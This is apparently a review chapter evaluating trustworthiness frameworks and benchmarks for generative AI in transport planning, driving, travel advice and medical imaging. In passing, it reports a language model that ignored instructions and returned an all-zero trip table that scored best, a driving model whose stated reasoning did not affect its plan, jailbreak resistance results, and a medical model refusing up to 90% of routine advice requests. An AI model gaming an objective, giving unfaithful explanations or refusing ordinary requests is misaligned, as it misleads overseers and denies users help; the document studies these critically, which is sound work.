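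Planning decisions can injure people, even though a planning tool doesn't steer vehicles. If a model underestimates how many children cross a road, the city may put the crossing in the wrong place. Several of Da and colleagues' examples also come from driverless cars and signal control, although they could fairly reply that they wrote about planning.

The six dimensions also omit liability. A watermark can show which model drafted a junction design, but it doesn't settle whether the developer, the consultant or the city pays after an accident. The dimensions don't cover effects on people who never chose to use the system either, such as a cyclist beside a driverless van, though the paper's section on simulation does mention pedestrians as something generative models tend to oversimplify. Also missing is fail-safe operation, one of the needs in NIST's concept note on critical infrastructure.

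### An experiment that measured something else

The section on trustworthiness illustrates risks and contains no measurements. The paper's one experiment tests whether a language model can correct a table of trips between 56 parts of a city. Such a table has 56 × 56 = 3,136 entries for each period. The aim was to minimise

(1/T) Σₜ (Oₜ − f(xₜ))²

where Oₜ is the traffic that sensors counted in period t and f(xₜ) is the traffic that a simulator produced from the table.

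When Da and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the whole table, the error ranged from about 94,000 to well over a million. The lowest error came when the model ignored its instructions and returned a table of zeros, meaning no trips at all. The model did much better when the researchers showed it only the road links with the largest errors and asked it to adjust the trips that contributed to them. With this method, it beat a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions by trial and recombination, over the same number of rounds. The improvement then levelled off, and the researchers recommend that transport experts choose which links to work on.

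They treat this as a test of performance, but it also shows a reliability risk. The model returned zeros in several runs, so a check that rewards agreement between answers might have given high confidence to a city with no traffic. A rule that a city must have some traffic would have rejected that result.

Other projects have measured trustworthiness in transport directly, including the driving benchmark AutoTrust and an audit, *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026). The audit also notes that existing governance instruments are still hard to apply to generative AI in transport.

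### Ten ways a traffic assistant can fail

One way to make a sector list easier to apply is to start from failures. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations*, review the use of language models in running roads, public transport and freight. They match ten types of failure with safeguards and tests:

| Failure | Safeguard or fallback | What to test |
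|---|---|---|
| Wrong type or severity of incident | Confirm critical facts and pass doubtful cases to a person | Severe incidents missed |
| Wrong location or direction | Check map data and road identifiers | Errors with ambiguous place names |
| Impossible route or unsafe signal phase | Apply independent limits and fall back on an approved controller | Unsafe proposals, and how many the checks reject |
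| Invented travel advice | Link messages to sources and verify disruptions | Factual errors, old data and inaccessible routes |
| Conflicting or missing data | Keep the uncertainty visible, or decline to answer | Disagreeing sensors and missing inputs |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Watch for change and reject uncertain cases | New places, new periods and rare events |
| Late answer or outage | Set a time limit, then use the existing policy or an operator | Longest delays, uptime and recovery |
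| Hidden instructions or misuse of tools | Limit permissions and isolate the code | Hostile requests |
| Leak of private data | Restrict access, redact and limit storage | Attempts to extract data |
| Operators accept errors without question | Require sign-off, train staff and assign responsibility | Whether operators notice mistakes |

Several of these have no counterpart in the six-part list. Late answers are one example, because a signal plan that arrives after the lights have changed is useless even if it is fair, private and well explained. In one simulated system, VLMLight, the language model's reasoning took 9.35 to 11.48 seconds, and the signal phase lasted 13 seconds. The tests didn't measure how often the model missed the deadline.

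Li and colleagues also distinguish independent checks from a model's review of its own work. VLMLight uses a language model to judge whether its plan is legal. iLLM-TSC gives the language model up to three attempts at a properly formatted answer before reverting to the original controller's decision. That protects against garbled output, but a well-formatted answer can still propose an unsafe signal phase. A system that turns road images into standard warning messages had the same problem. It formatted the messages well but was poor at identifying which lanes were open.

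On liability, they propose keeping records that link each recommendation to the version of the model and its tools, and to the person who approved it. After an accident, investigators could use these records to examine what the supplier, the agency and the operator each contributed. Legal liability would still depend on local law and contracts.

The failure table omits fairness, perhaps because poor service to one district doesn't look like a malfunction. The safeguards it lists are proposals that still need testing in each use. Of the 127 reports in the review, 97 tested a model offline or in simulation against a numerical reference, 26 demonstrated a system without such a test, and three described only a concept. One described a limited live pilot, and none documented sustained routine use.

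The pilot used Traffic-R1, a system for controlling traffic signals, at ten junctions. Over six weeks, the researchers alternated it with manual control and compared weekday evening peaks. The average queue was 31.3 with the system and 34.5 without it, in units the researchers didn't state. This is a 9% reduction, but they didn't match the weeks for traffic demand, so some of the difference could be due to quieter weeks. Experts also had to approve the routine plans.

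### Different needs in different parts of transport

In *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics*, Cinà, Scodeller and colleagues (2026) divide transport into six areas and ask what each needs. They cover machine learning in general, so much of their evidence concerns older kinds of model. Their five dimensions are robustness, explainability, fairness, privacy and sustainability.

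| Area | Main needs | Case studies |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle control | Real-time checks and protection of data about drivers | 21 |
| Traffic management | Privacy, security, equal treatment of users and areas, less pollution | 10 |
| Transportation management, including public transport planning | Protection of data such as travel-card records, fair allocation of services | 6 |
| Traveller information | Up-to-date advice with clear reasons | 4 |
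| Freight and supply chains | Energy efficiency, resilience, equal service across regions | 12 |
| Emergency management | Accurate data and fair distribution of help | 2 |

This division helps an agency set priorities, since a system that brakes a bus needs different tests from one that suggests a museum. It also shows where there is little research. Only five case studies address fairness, three in deliveries and two in emergency response. None concerns traffic management or public transport, where the review calls for fair treatment of users and communities. The six-part list's example of underserved districts therefore points to a gap in the evidence.

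Cinà and colleagues found no case study that covered all the dimensions, and most addressed one or a few. Their summary table lists 17 case studies each for sustainability and privacy, 12 for robustness and nine for explainability. These counts are approximate, because the table puts a tourism study that uses explainable AI under privacy. In one of the more practical examples, researchers tested a system at Infrabel, which runs Belgium's railway network. The system gave control-room staff predictions with explanations during live operations.

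Cinà and colleagues include sustainability among the dimensions of trustworthiness, meaning mainly the energy, emissions and cost of running the models. Da and colleagues don't list it as a dimension, but they do call for measures of carbon emissions and greener travel as goals of transport planning. An agency might need both, since an efficient model could still recommend a road that increases traffic.

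The two reviews from 2026 disagree about travel advice. Cinà and colleagues say that security and safety aren't the focus for traveller information, because failures mainly affect comfort. Li and colleagues include missed and inaccessible services among the consequences of invented advice. The second view seems better, because a wrong answer about a lift can leave a wheelchair user stranded on a platform.

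### When the EU AI Act treats transport AI as high-risk

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems on risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and security. *On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility* (Conti, Perinello and Salviati, 2026) states in its abstract that the Act classifies transportation AI as high-risk. It later explains, more narrowly and accurately, that the class covers safety components, whose failure could endanger people.

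Under the Act as adopted in 2024, transport AI can fall into this class in two ways. Annex III lists safety components used in managing and operating road traffic. The class also includes AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, if the product needs an independent assessment. For cars, trains, aircraft and ships, however, the Act leaves most of the detailed requirements to each industry's own legislation.

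An AI system that controls traffic lights could therefore be high-risk, while one that forecasts demand for next year's bus timetable probably isn't. A timetable chatbot would normally be subject only to a transparency duty, to tell passengers they are dealing with AI. Many of the planning tools that Da and colleagues describe would not be high-risk, even when their advice affects where a city spends its money.

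Conti and colleagues write that the Act becomes fully applicable in August 2026, with an extension to August 2027 for high-risk systems embedded in products. Those dates come from the original law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to no later than December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for products. An operator should therefore take its deadline from the current text of the Act and its amendments rather than from the review.

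### Scoring 35 studies against the Act

Conti and colleagues searched one database for work on language models in urban mobility and kept 35 studies. They scored each from 1 to 5 on criteria drawn from the Act. A score of 1 means the study doesn't mention the subject, 3 means it includes a one-off test, and 5 means it builds the requirement fully into development. The abstract refers to nine criteria, but the analysis uses eight.

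| Criterion | What the duty applies to | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Defined measures of accuracy | High-risk systems | 3.03 |
| Robustness and resistance to attack | High-risk systems | 1.57 |
| Cybersecurity | General-purpose models with systemic risk | 1.17 |
| Adversarial testing | General-purpose models with systemic risk | 1.11 |
| Testing in real conditions or against attacks | High-risk systems | 1.09 |
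| Measures against systemic risks | General-purpose models with systemic risk | 1.06 |
| Watermarks on AI-generated content | Generative systems | 1.03 |
| Summary of training data | General-purpose models | 1.00 |

Researchers evidently measure accuracy but neglect attacks. Cinà and colleagues similarly found that research on robustness in transport mostly covers natural faults, such as broken sensors. Conti and colleagues also report that only two of the 35 studies implemented any security measure and only one took a concrete step to protect privacy. Six included some mechanism for reliability, such as validating the output or comparing several answers.

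The scores are much weaker evidence about legal compliance. Only three of the eight criteria come from the rules for high-risk systems. Three others are duties of companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models, so it makes little sense to mark down a traffic study that uses GPT-2 for not meeting them. The review's table lists no language model for two of the 35 studies. Because most of the research describes prototypes that are not on the market, Conti and colleagues left out duties that arise mainly at deployment, including human oversight and incident reporting. But these duties are among the most important for a traffic control room.

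Because a few studies scored well, the review concludes that priorities hold compliance back more than technology does. That conclusion rests largely on one study of fleet dispatching. On the three vulnerability criteria, the 35 studies together scored 12 points above the minimum, and eight of those points came from this study. The review's text mentions a maximum of 5 in this category, but the scores in its table imply that no study got more than 4. The dispatching study shows that researchers can test such a system for weaknesses before publishing. The scores give no evidence on the harder question of whether a city could do the same for a system that runs its traffic lights all year.

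## Transport measured: a driving benchmark and an audit of travel advice

The six dimensions for transport planning came without measurements, but two other projects supply some. AutoTrust, a benchmark, scores vision-language models on questions about road scenes. An audit from September 2026 compares the travel advice that language models give to different kinds of people. It also tests artificial crash records and analyzes attitudes to AI.

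### AutoTrust's five dimensions

Xing, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *AutoTrust*, put together more than 18,000 questions about over 10,000 driving scenes. The questions cover five dimensions:

- trustfulness: the model's answers are correct, and it recognises when it may be wrong
- safety: it withstands attacks, false information in the prompt and malicious instructions
- robustness: it copes with unusual scenes and unusual wording
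- privacy: it doesn't reveal sensitive information about people, vehicles or places in the picture
- fairness: it answers equally well whoever is driving and whoever is on the road

AutoTrust's term "trustfulness" is odd, since the word usually means a readiness to trust others. Most frameworks call this dimension truthfulness. AutoTrust leaves out explainability and responsibility, which the planning list includes.

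Suppose a camera on a bus photographs a junction. To test trustfulness, a tester might ask the model whether there is a cyclist on the right, and to test robustness, ask the same about a picture taken at night. For privacy, the tester could ask for the number plate of the car ahead. For fairness, the tester could add that the bus driver is a 70-year-old woman and see whether the model gets more answers wrong.

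The preprint *AutoTrust* (2024) drew on existing driving datasets and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write some of the questions. It tested two general models, GPT-4o-mini and the open-source LLaVA-v1.6, and four driving models: DriveLM-Agent, DriveLM-Challenge, Dolphins and EM-VLM4AD. The use of GPT-4o could favour GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same family. All six models date from 2023 or 2024, so their scores are little help in choosing a model today.

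Xing and colleagues report that the two general models were more trustworthy overall than the models fine-tuned for driving, which surprised them. DriveLM-Agent was particularly likely to disclose sensitive information. Both kinds of model were vulnerable to attacks and struggled to treat different environments and populations equally.

### Do general models beat driving models?

The overall result has some exceptions. In the *AutoTrust* preprint, driving models do best on one measure of uncertainty and against some attacks in which the attacker can see the model's inner workings.

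The uncertainty measure counts an answer as a success when the model is sure and right, or unsure and wrong. A model that answered only 30 of 100 questions correctly, but was sure of exactly those 30, would score 100%. A model can therefore lead on this measure and still be unreliable on driving questions. The preprint's text and table are also inconsistent about which model was most overconfident, so the uncertainty results warrant some caution.

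A bigger problem is that the six models differ in size, age and underlying language model as well as in their training on driving. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *CausalDriveBench*, testing ten driving models and three general ones on 7,285 questions about what causes a car to behave as it does. In one example, a car approaches a green light with a pedestrian waiting at the kerb and a parked vehicle nearby. The car keeps going because of the light. The pedestrian doesn't affect the car yet but would by stepping out, and the parked vehicle is irrelevant.

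The general models averaged 66.5% and the driving models 48.3%. Chembu and colleagues also compared each of four driving models with a general model built on the same language model. The table shows three of these pairs.

| Driving model | General model | Driving model's score | General model's score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenREAD | Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.8% | 66.0% | −2.3 |
| UniDrive-VLA | Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.9% | 66.0% | −11.2 |
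| Alpamayo-1.5 | Cosmos-Reason-2 | 36.9% | 70.6% | −33.7 |

Driving models did worse in every pair, which supports AutoTrust's finding. But the size of the loss varied greatly, even between two models with the same base. Chembu and colleagues attribute the variation to the rewards used in training. The loss was largest when the reward tied a model's reasoning to the path the car took, and smallest when it graded the model's answers separately. This explanation is plausible, but four pairs are too few to rule out others.

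Some of the loss may come from how the models formatted their answers rather than from their reasoning. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if their software couldn't read it as "yes", "no" or a letter. Random guessing would have scored 45.8%, and four driving models, including Alpamayo-1.5, scored less. A model that no longer answers in the requested format could easily do worse than chance. The general pattern also has exceptions. The driving model ImpromptuVLA came second of the 13, and the top "general" model, Cosmos-Reason-2, had extra training on the physical world.

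Other evidence shows that training on driving can help. In *WaymoQA* (2025), a Qwen model fine-tuned on the dataset's own driving questions got the best results on most measures of open-ended answers, though training on the same kind of question gave it an advantage. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) tested this more strictly by training Qwen3-VL-8B on questions about pictures and then having it drive in a simulator. Its average driving score rose from 0.9 to 8.0, although it had no driving training in the simulator.

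AutoTrust's result therefore seems right for the models it tested, and the later work suggests that careless fine-tuning is a common cause. A transit agency choosing a model for a driverless shuttle would do better to test each candidate before and after any fine-tuning than to prefer a general model on the strength of these findings.

### What answers about pictures show about a moving vehicle

AutoTrust tests perception and doesn't require models to steer or brake. A correct answer about a cyclist is useful evidence, since a system that can't identify cyclists probably can't avoid them. But a correct answer doesn't show that the vehicle would slow down in time.

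In *DriveHierarchy*, 15 open-source models answered questions about driving scenes and then drove in 100 simulated scenarios. The driving score multiplied marks for completing the route, safety and efficiency, so a car couldn't make up for a crash by arriving early. Models that recognised objects and distances well tended to drive better (rank correlation 0.66). The link was weaker for questions about what would happen next (0.42). One driving model, ReasonDrive, came twelfth on the questions and fourth at driving. Even the best driver, Gemma 3 27B, averaged only 12.6, apparently out of 100, so the study mostly compares models that drive badly.

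Chembu and colleagues found almost no relationship between the accuracy of a model's answers and how far its planned path strayed from the one the real car had taken. The correlation was −0.1, but with only 13 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.62 to 0.48, so a moderate link is still possible. The two studies also measure different things, because copying a recorded path doesn't require a model to recover from its own mistakes.

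A driving model's written explanation may have no effect on the path it plans. In one scene, Chembu and colleagues replaced Alpamayo-1.5's written reasoning with rationales for contradictory actions, and the planned path stayed the same. A sensible explanation therefore doesn't prove that the plan is sensible, though a single scene can't show how often the explanation has no effect.

Models can even answer without an image. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) tested 12 models on clean images, damaged images and text alone. The models often gave plausible answers based on general knowledge or hints in the question. If most images in a dataset show moving traffic, for instance, a model can score well by always answering that the car ahead is moving. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) found the same weakness in six open-source models, which made confident decisions without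 an image.

A trustworthy driving model should also detect when a picture doesn't contain enough information. Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026) tested this with matched questions in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. The best model without extra training answered 67.31% of questions correctly when the evidence was strong. But it correctly answered or abstained and also identified all the relevant evidence on only 21.55% of the matched questions.

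The questions themselves can be faulty. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) warns that many reference answers in existing driving datasets can't be worked out from the pictures alone. On such questions, guessing the expected answer earns a higher score than responding that the pictures don't show enough to tell. Anyone using AutoTrust's scores could check for this by rerunning the questions without the pictures. If a model's score hardly fell, the original score would be a poor measure of how well the model interprets pictures.

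### An audit of travel advice

Most passengers will get travel advice from generative AI long before they ride in a vehicle that uses it. In *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?*, Amir Rafe and Subasish Das of Texas State University examine whether that advice depends on who is asking.

The audit covered four small, inexpensive models: Mistral Nemo 12B, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano. In April and May 2026, the researchers asked each model about cycling and walking safety, public transport, driving in bad weather, and congestion pricing (charging drivers to use busy roads). Each question began with one of 12 personas, which varied in age, gender, race and whether the person lived in a city or the country. In one example, a 16-year-old Hispanic girl from a small town on the Texas border says she walks and shares lifts,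 then asks how to drive in heavy rain or fog.

Rafe and Das repeated every combination 30 times, for a total of 4 × 12 × 4 × 30 = 5,760 answers. Two judge models, Qwen 3.6 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored the answers from 0 to 4 on eight scales:

- caution
- acknowledgement of risks
- language about fairness and access
- technical detail
- practical steps
- hedging
- references to particular places
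- mention of costs

Neither judge came from the same company as any model under test, which reduces the danger of a judge favouring its own family's style.

### Measuring how much the advice differs

To compare two personas, Rafe and Das use the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far one set of scores has to move to become the other. With two sets of n scores each, x₁ … xₙ and y₁ … yₙ, it is

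W₂ = √( min (1/n) Σ ‖xᵢ − y_π(i)‖² )

where π is a way of pairing the scores, and the minimum is over all possible pairings.

Suppose one persona's answers score 1, 2 and 3 for caution, and another's score 2, 3 and 4. The best pairing matches 1 with 2, 2 with 3 and 3 with 4. Each score moves by one point, so the distance is √((1 + 1 + 1)/3) = 1. Leaving the 2 and the 3 in place and moving the 1 to 4 gives a larger value, √((0 + 0 + 9)/3) ≈ 1.73, because squaring gives long moves more weight.

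The distance also reflects differences that are lost in an average. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 2, 2, 2 have the same mean but are √(2/3) ≈ 0.82 apart. In the audit, each answer is a point with eight coordinates, one per scale. For each model and topic, Rafe and Das average the distance over all 66 pairs of personas.

They also calculate an approximation that assumes the scores follow bell curves. The table shows both figures, averaged over the four models. The audit reports a direct distance of 1.96 for congestion pricing, and the other direct distances can be calculated from its detailed results.

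| Topic | Direct distance | Bell-curve approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion pricing | 1.96 | 1.48 |
| Public transport | 1.72 | 1.30 |
| Cycling and walking | 1.66 | 1.29 |
| Bad weather | 1.46 | 0.93 |

Advice varied between personas most on congestion pricing and least on bad weather. Rafe and Das suggest that a person's background affects models' advice more on contested policies than on factual safety procedures. In their abstract, they report up to 1.6 times as much variation for contested topics, but that ratio comes from the approximation (1.48/0.93). The direct distances, which they say they use for all substantive comparisons, give a ratio of about 1.3 (1.96/1.46).

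### Personas or ordinary variation?

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so some distance would appear even if the persona had no effect. For example, the answers given to one persona might score 1, 2 and 3 in one batch and 2, 2 and 4 in the next. These batches are 0.82 apart, although the persona and the question are the same. With 30 answers and eight scales, this background distance could be large.

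Rafe and Das describe how varied each persona's answers are, but they don't measure the distance between two batches of answers from the same persona. The figure of 1.96 therefore combines differences between personas with ordinary variation within each persona's answers, and the two can't be separated.

The audit's error margins suggest the same problem. The researchers resampled the answers and used a bell-curve approximation to get a 95% interval for each of the 16 combinations of model and topic. In nine of them, the original estimate is below the interval, probably because resampling adds random variation, which the measure counts as distance.

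The contrast between topics has the same weakness. If models give nearly everyone the same tips about rain, the distances will be smaller for weather even if personas affect both topics equally.

Better evidence comes from the part of the squared distance that depends only on the personas' average scores, because averaging 30 answers removes much of the random variation. This part averages 1.37 for congestion pricing and 0.48 for bad weather, so something in the personas probably did change the advice, and more for pricing.

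The researchers could find out how much more by shuffling their existing data. For each model and topic, they could pool the 360 answers, deal them at random into 12 groups of 30, and recalculate the average distance. Repeating this many times would show what distance to expect by chance. They already use this kind of shuffling for their crash records.

### Is different advice unfair?

Some of the differences in advice may be sensible, because the audit's personas vary in where they live and how they travel as well as in race, age and gender. A teenager who walks to school and a pensioner who drives to hospital should get different advice about fog, and a rural persona who names a small town will naturally get more references to local roads.

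The distance also measures only how much the advice differs between groups, not whether one group's advice is worse. A distance of zero does not guarantee fairness either, because a model that told everyone to take the stairs would give wheelchair users advice they could not follow.

Rafe and Das accept this. They write that their measure sets no standard for fair advice, and that the same pattern could be either sensitivity to a user's situation or discrimination. They also point out that personas are only cues in a prompt, so the audit shows how models react to those cues, not what real passengers experience.

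The differences in average scores are fairly small. Answers to the persona of an urban, nonbinary teenager from a racial minority scored 0.42 points above average for language about fairness, while answers to a white, urban teenage girl scored 0.26 below. The gap of 0.68 is noticeable on a scale from 0 to 4, but it might only mean that a model added a sentence about access to public transport. The design also puts Black, Hispanic and Asian personas into one "minority" category, so it can't show whether models treat these groups differently from each other.

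Before launching a chatbot, a transit agency could run a cleaner test by changing only one trait, such as race, while keeping the place, means of transport and question the same. Staff would then check whether the answers are equally accurate and useful. If the chatbot told one group about a discount but not another, the agency would have clear evidence of unfair treatment.

### How far the judges agreed

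The audit measures agreement between the judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the level of agreement expected by chance. A negative value means the judges disagreed more than chance would predict.

| Scale | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Caution | 0.419 |
| Acknowledgement of risks | 0.408 |
| Practical steps | 0.318 |
| References to places | 0.212 |
| Hedging | 0.201 |
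| Language about fairness | 0.133 |
| Mention of costs | −0.110 |
| Technical detail | −0.353 |

Even the best of these is low. The scale for language about fairness, the one most relevant to equity, is among the worst, and Rafe and Das advise interpreting its results cautiously.

They also reply that the two judges ranked the models in the same order on the scales with positive agreement, so comparisons remain useful even if the absolute scores don't. The scores for technical detail partly support this. DeepSeek gave an average of 1.63 and Qwen 0.54, a difference of 1.09 points, and the typical gap between their scores for the same answer was 1.12. Nearly all of the disagreement could therefore come from one judge being stricter throughout, which wouldn't by itself create differences between personas. But a ranking of four models is a weak test of whether the judges agree about 12 personas.

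Rafe and Das kept all eight scales in the distance because dropping some after seeing the results would have given them too much freedom to shape the outcome. That is a good reason not to replace the main figure, but they could still have published a second one without the two worst scales, or had people score a sample of the answers. They propose human scoring for future work.

### Artificial crash records

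The second part of the audit concerns synthetic data that planners might use in place of real crash records. A city could use this data to study dangerous roads, for example, but if the data were wrong, it might improve the wrong junctions.

Rafe and Das used 110,001 fatal crashes from 2020, 2023 and 2024 in the Fatality Analysis Reporting System, the US government's census of such crashes. They produced three synthetic datasets of the same size, each with a different method. The first, a Gaussian copula, reproduces how common each value is and how strongly variables rise and fall together. The second, a chain of decision trees, generates one variable at a time using the variables already generated. The third adds random noise to real records and serves as a control, because its output should stay close to the original.

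Checking one variable at a time isn't enough. A synthetic dataset could have the right number of crashes in snow and the right number in July, but put some of the snow in July. The audit therefore uses a test called maximum mean discrepancy, which compares whole records. With a function k that measures how similar two records are, the squared discrepancy is

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] − 2E[k(x, y)] + E[k(y, y′)]

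where x and x′ are real records, y and y′ are synthetic ones, and E means the average. If both sets follow the same pattern, a real record resembles a synthetic one as much as it resembles another real one, and the terms cancel out. Rafe and Das made the comparison within each year. They then shuffled the labels "real" and "synthetic" 200 times to see how large a discrepancy chance could produce.

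| Method | Discrepancy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of decision trees | 3.16 | below 0.001 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.12 | 0.105 |
| Real records with noise | 0.44 | 0.825 |

The decision trees clearly failed. They produced too many of the most common values and failed separate tests for weather, light, injury severity and urban or rural location. The stated p-value is too precise, though, because 200 shuffles can't establish one much below 0.005.

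Rafe and Das call the copula result (p = 0.105) borderline and suggest that the method distorts combinations of variables. The result is weak evidence of distortion. It is also weak evidence that the copula is accurate, because each comparison used at most 1,000 records from each source and could have missed a real difference.

All three methods are classical statistical techniques, not generative AI in the sense of a language model or an image generator, so the result can't show whether a language model would invent realistic crashes. Rafe and Das acknowledge this and warn that a file in their code with "llm" in its name contains no records from a language model. They present the test as one that agencies could require before using synthetic data, which is a sensible use of it whatever method produced the data. They propose trying it on a language model next.

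### Attitudes to AI in general

For the third part, Rafe and Das analysed a Pew Research Center survey of 4,538 US adults from August 2024. The main question was how AI would affect the United States over the next 20 years, with five possible answers from very positive to very negative. It did not mention transport, and someone who worries about AI and jobs may still be happy to ask a chatbot about buses.

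The researchers divided respondents into 84 groups by age, gender, race and whether they lived in a metropolitan area. Only 32 groups had 30 or more people, so the statistical model pulled uncertain estimates towards the overall average. The effects ranged in size from 0.002 to 0.860 on a logarithmic scale, with an average of 0.197. The largest effect means that a group's odds of a more positive or more negative answer differed from the average by a factor of about 2.4 (e^0.860). The average effect corresponds to a factor of about 1.2.

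People who had used generative AI were more optimistic about it, but the survey can't show whether using it made them optimistic or optimists were more likely to try it. Rafe and Das make no causal claim. The survey supports their modest conclusion that one national average hides real differences. They describe the survey as background on public opinion, not as a measure of support for AI in transport, so a transit agency would still have to ask its own passengers about its own chatbot.

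### Why the combined risk index is fragile

Rafe and Das combine the measures of advice, crash data and attitudes into a Sociotechnical Risk Index for each model and topic. They rescale the measures to run from 0 to 1, arrange them in a matrix with one column for each, and weight the columns equally. They then multiply the weighted matrix by its own transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped). The index is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of the result. It is high when the columns contain large values that rise and fall together.

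Oddly, bad weather has the highest average risk of the four topics, at 1.297, even though its advice varied least between personas. Rescaling may be the reason. If the researchers rescaled each topic separately, as their description suggests, a topic with tiny differences could look as risky as one with large differences. For example, gaps of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 points would become 0, 0.5 and 1, and so would gaps of 0, 1 and 2 points.

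The crash data and the survey have the same values for all four topics, so they can't explain how the topics rank. Rafe and Das acknowledge this, and also that nothing links the personas, the crashes and the survey respondents to each other. Including the crash data and survey therefore makes the index look more comprehensive without showing which kind of advice is riskier.

The researchers then sorted the 16 combinations of model and topic into five tiers of readiness for approval. When they tried other weights, an average of 75% of the combinations changed tier, well above the 20% they had set as the most they would accept. TrustGen's rankings also depend on how its dimensions are weighted, but those dimensions at least describe the same model.

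The tiers are also relative, because they depend on percentiles of the 16 results. One combination will always be in the top tier and four in the bottom, even if all 16 are safe or all 16 are dangerous. If all were dangerous, a regulator who used such tiers would still approve the best one.

Rafe and Das reply that the tiers are only an illustration, and that regulators should use the continuous index and publish how sensitive it is to the weights. Publishing the sensitivity is good advice, but here the results undermine the index. The scores run from 1.07 to 1.44, a range of 0.37. Small changes in the weights give each score a margin of between 0.45 and 0.57 either way, which is wider than the gap between the safest and the riskiest combination. An agency would learn more from the three sets of results separately, since it would fix unequal advice by changing the chatbot and bad crash data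 by changing the generator.

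## Healthcare: general dimensions meet clinical use

Hospitals, doctors and patients use generative AI to summarise records, draft reports on scans, and answer questions about symptoms and medicines. Researchers mostly judge these systems on the same dimensions as general-purpose chatbots, such as truthfulness and privacy. The World Health Organization (WHO) instead starts from how people use the technology and also considers harm to whole health systems.

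### Six dimensions from 69 papers

Aljohani, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Trustworthiness of Large Language Models in Healthcare*, reviewed research on truthfulness, privacy, safety, robustness, fairness and explainability. They searched medical databases, preprints, journals and the main AI conferences, concentrating on work published after 2021, and found 30,595 papers. After removing duplicates, they kept the 69 that specifically addressed these subjects in healthcare.

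They write that their screening identified the dimensions, which follow TrustLLM. But all six names were already among the search terms, so the search was unlikely to find a dimension the team hadn't thought of. The terms they mention don't include informed consent, patient autonomy or human oversight, and they acknowledge that the survey doesn't fully explore these subjects.

The table gives an invented example of each kind of failure, with a finding or test from the survey.

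| Dimension | What failure could look like in a clinic | From the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | A chatbot tells a parent to give ten times the right dose | Models lack good ways to trace a claim to its source |
| Privacy | Someone works out which patient an anonymous record describes | Medalpaca, a medical model, can retain sensitive data from its training |
| Safety | A model explains how to forge a prescription | Public medical models did badly on MedSafetyBench, which has 1,800 harmful requests |
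| Robustness | A nurse rewords a question and gets different advice | Medical models may be more sensitive to rewording than general ones |
| Fairness | A model gives worse advice to Black patients | Models often amplified racial and gender biases in clinical scenarios |
| Explainability | A doctor can't find out why a model suggests a lower dose | MedExQA tests medical question answering with several explanations per answer |

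"Safety" is the label most likely to mislead a hospital. Healthcare staff use "patient safety" to mean preventing harm from care, including harm from wrong doses. Aljohani and colleagues define safety more narrowly: a safe model doesn't answer questions that could harm patients or staff. A chatbot that refused every dangerous request but got children's doses wrong would count as safe but untruthful under this definition. Their survey's abstract, however, uses the word more broadly to include medical errors. Readers therefore need to know which definition the testers used to interpret a high safety score.

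The August 2026 review *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* concentrates on robustness and explainability. It distinguishes a language model's explanations of its own output from explanations produced by another language model or a different kind of program. This matters to a doctor checking a dose, because a model explaining its own answer may repeat the mistake. The review also calls for frameworks to respect four principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting patients' choices and treating people justly. The survey has no dimension for patients' choices. A model could recommend an operation truthfully and fairly without mentioning that the patient may decline it.

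### CARES: questions about medical images

*CARES* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested vision-language models on about 18,000 medical images and 41,000 questions. The images came from seven existing datasets and covered 27 parts of the body and 16 imaging types, including X-rays, MRI scans and microscope slides. Some questions were yes-or-no or multiple-choice. Others were open questions that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote from medical reports, and GPT-4 also scored the models' answers to these.

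The five dimensions are trustfulness, fairness, safety, privacy and robustness. Xia and colleagues tested trustfulness by checking whether each model's answers were correct, then asking the model whether it was sure. The table shows some of the results for four medical and two general models, all now outdated. The first two columns of figures are averages over four datasets.

| Model | Type | Sure and right, or unsure and wrong | Sure but wrong | Refused jailbreaks | Refused questions about private facts |
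|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | Medical | 45.4% | 38.3% | 30.2% | 2.7% |
| Med-Flamingo | Medical | 33.7% | 59.1% | 0% | 0.8% |
| MedVInT | Medical | 32.9% | 52.9% | 0% | 0% |
| RadFM | Medical | 35.9% | 58.5% | 0.7% | 0% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | General | 42.5% | 44.7% | 1.1% | 14.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | General | 50.7% | 39.6% | 5.4% | 10.4% |

Two averages in this table differ from those Xia and colleagues printed. They give 38.41% for LLaVA-Med in the first column and 16.96% for Qwen-VL-Chat in the second, but neither matches their results for the four datasets, so both are recalculated here. Qwen-VL-Chat appears far less overconfident than any medical model in the printed averages, but after recalculation LLaVA-Med is slightly less overconfident than Qwen-VL-Chat.

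LLaVA-Med resisted jailbreaks best, but it also refused up to 90% of routine requests for medical advice. The other models refused too rarely. Two models trained on radiology images almost never declined to answer when tested on other types of image, such as photographs of the eye, even though the prompt allowed them to decline.

The fairness results come from real differences between patients in the datasets. Models generally did best for people aged 40 to 60 and worse for older people, which Xia and colleagues attribute to unbalanced training data. Accuracy also varied by race. Differences between men and women were small for chest X-rays but larger for heart scans and skin images.

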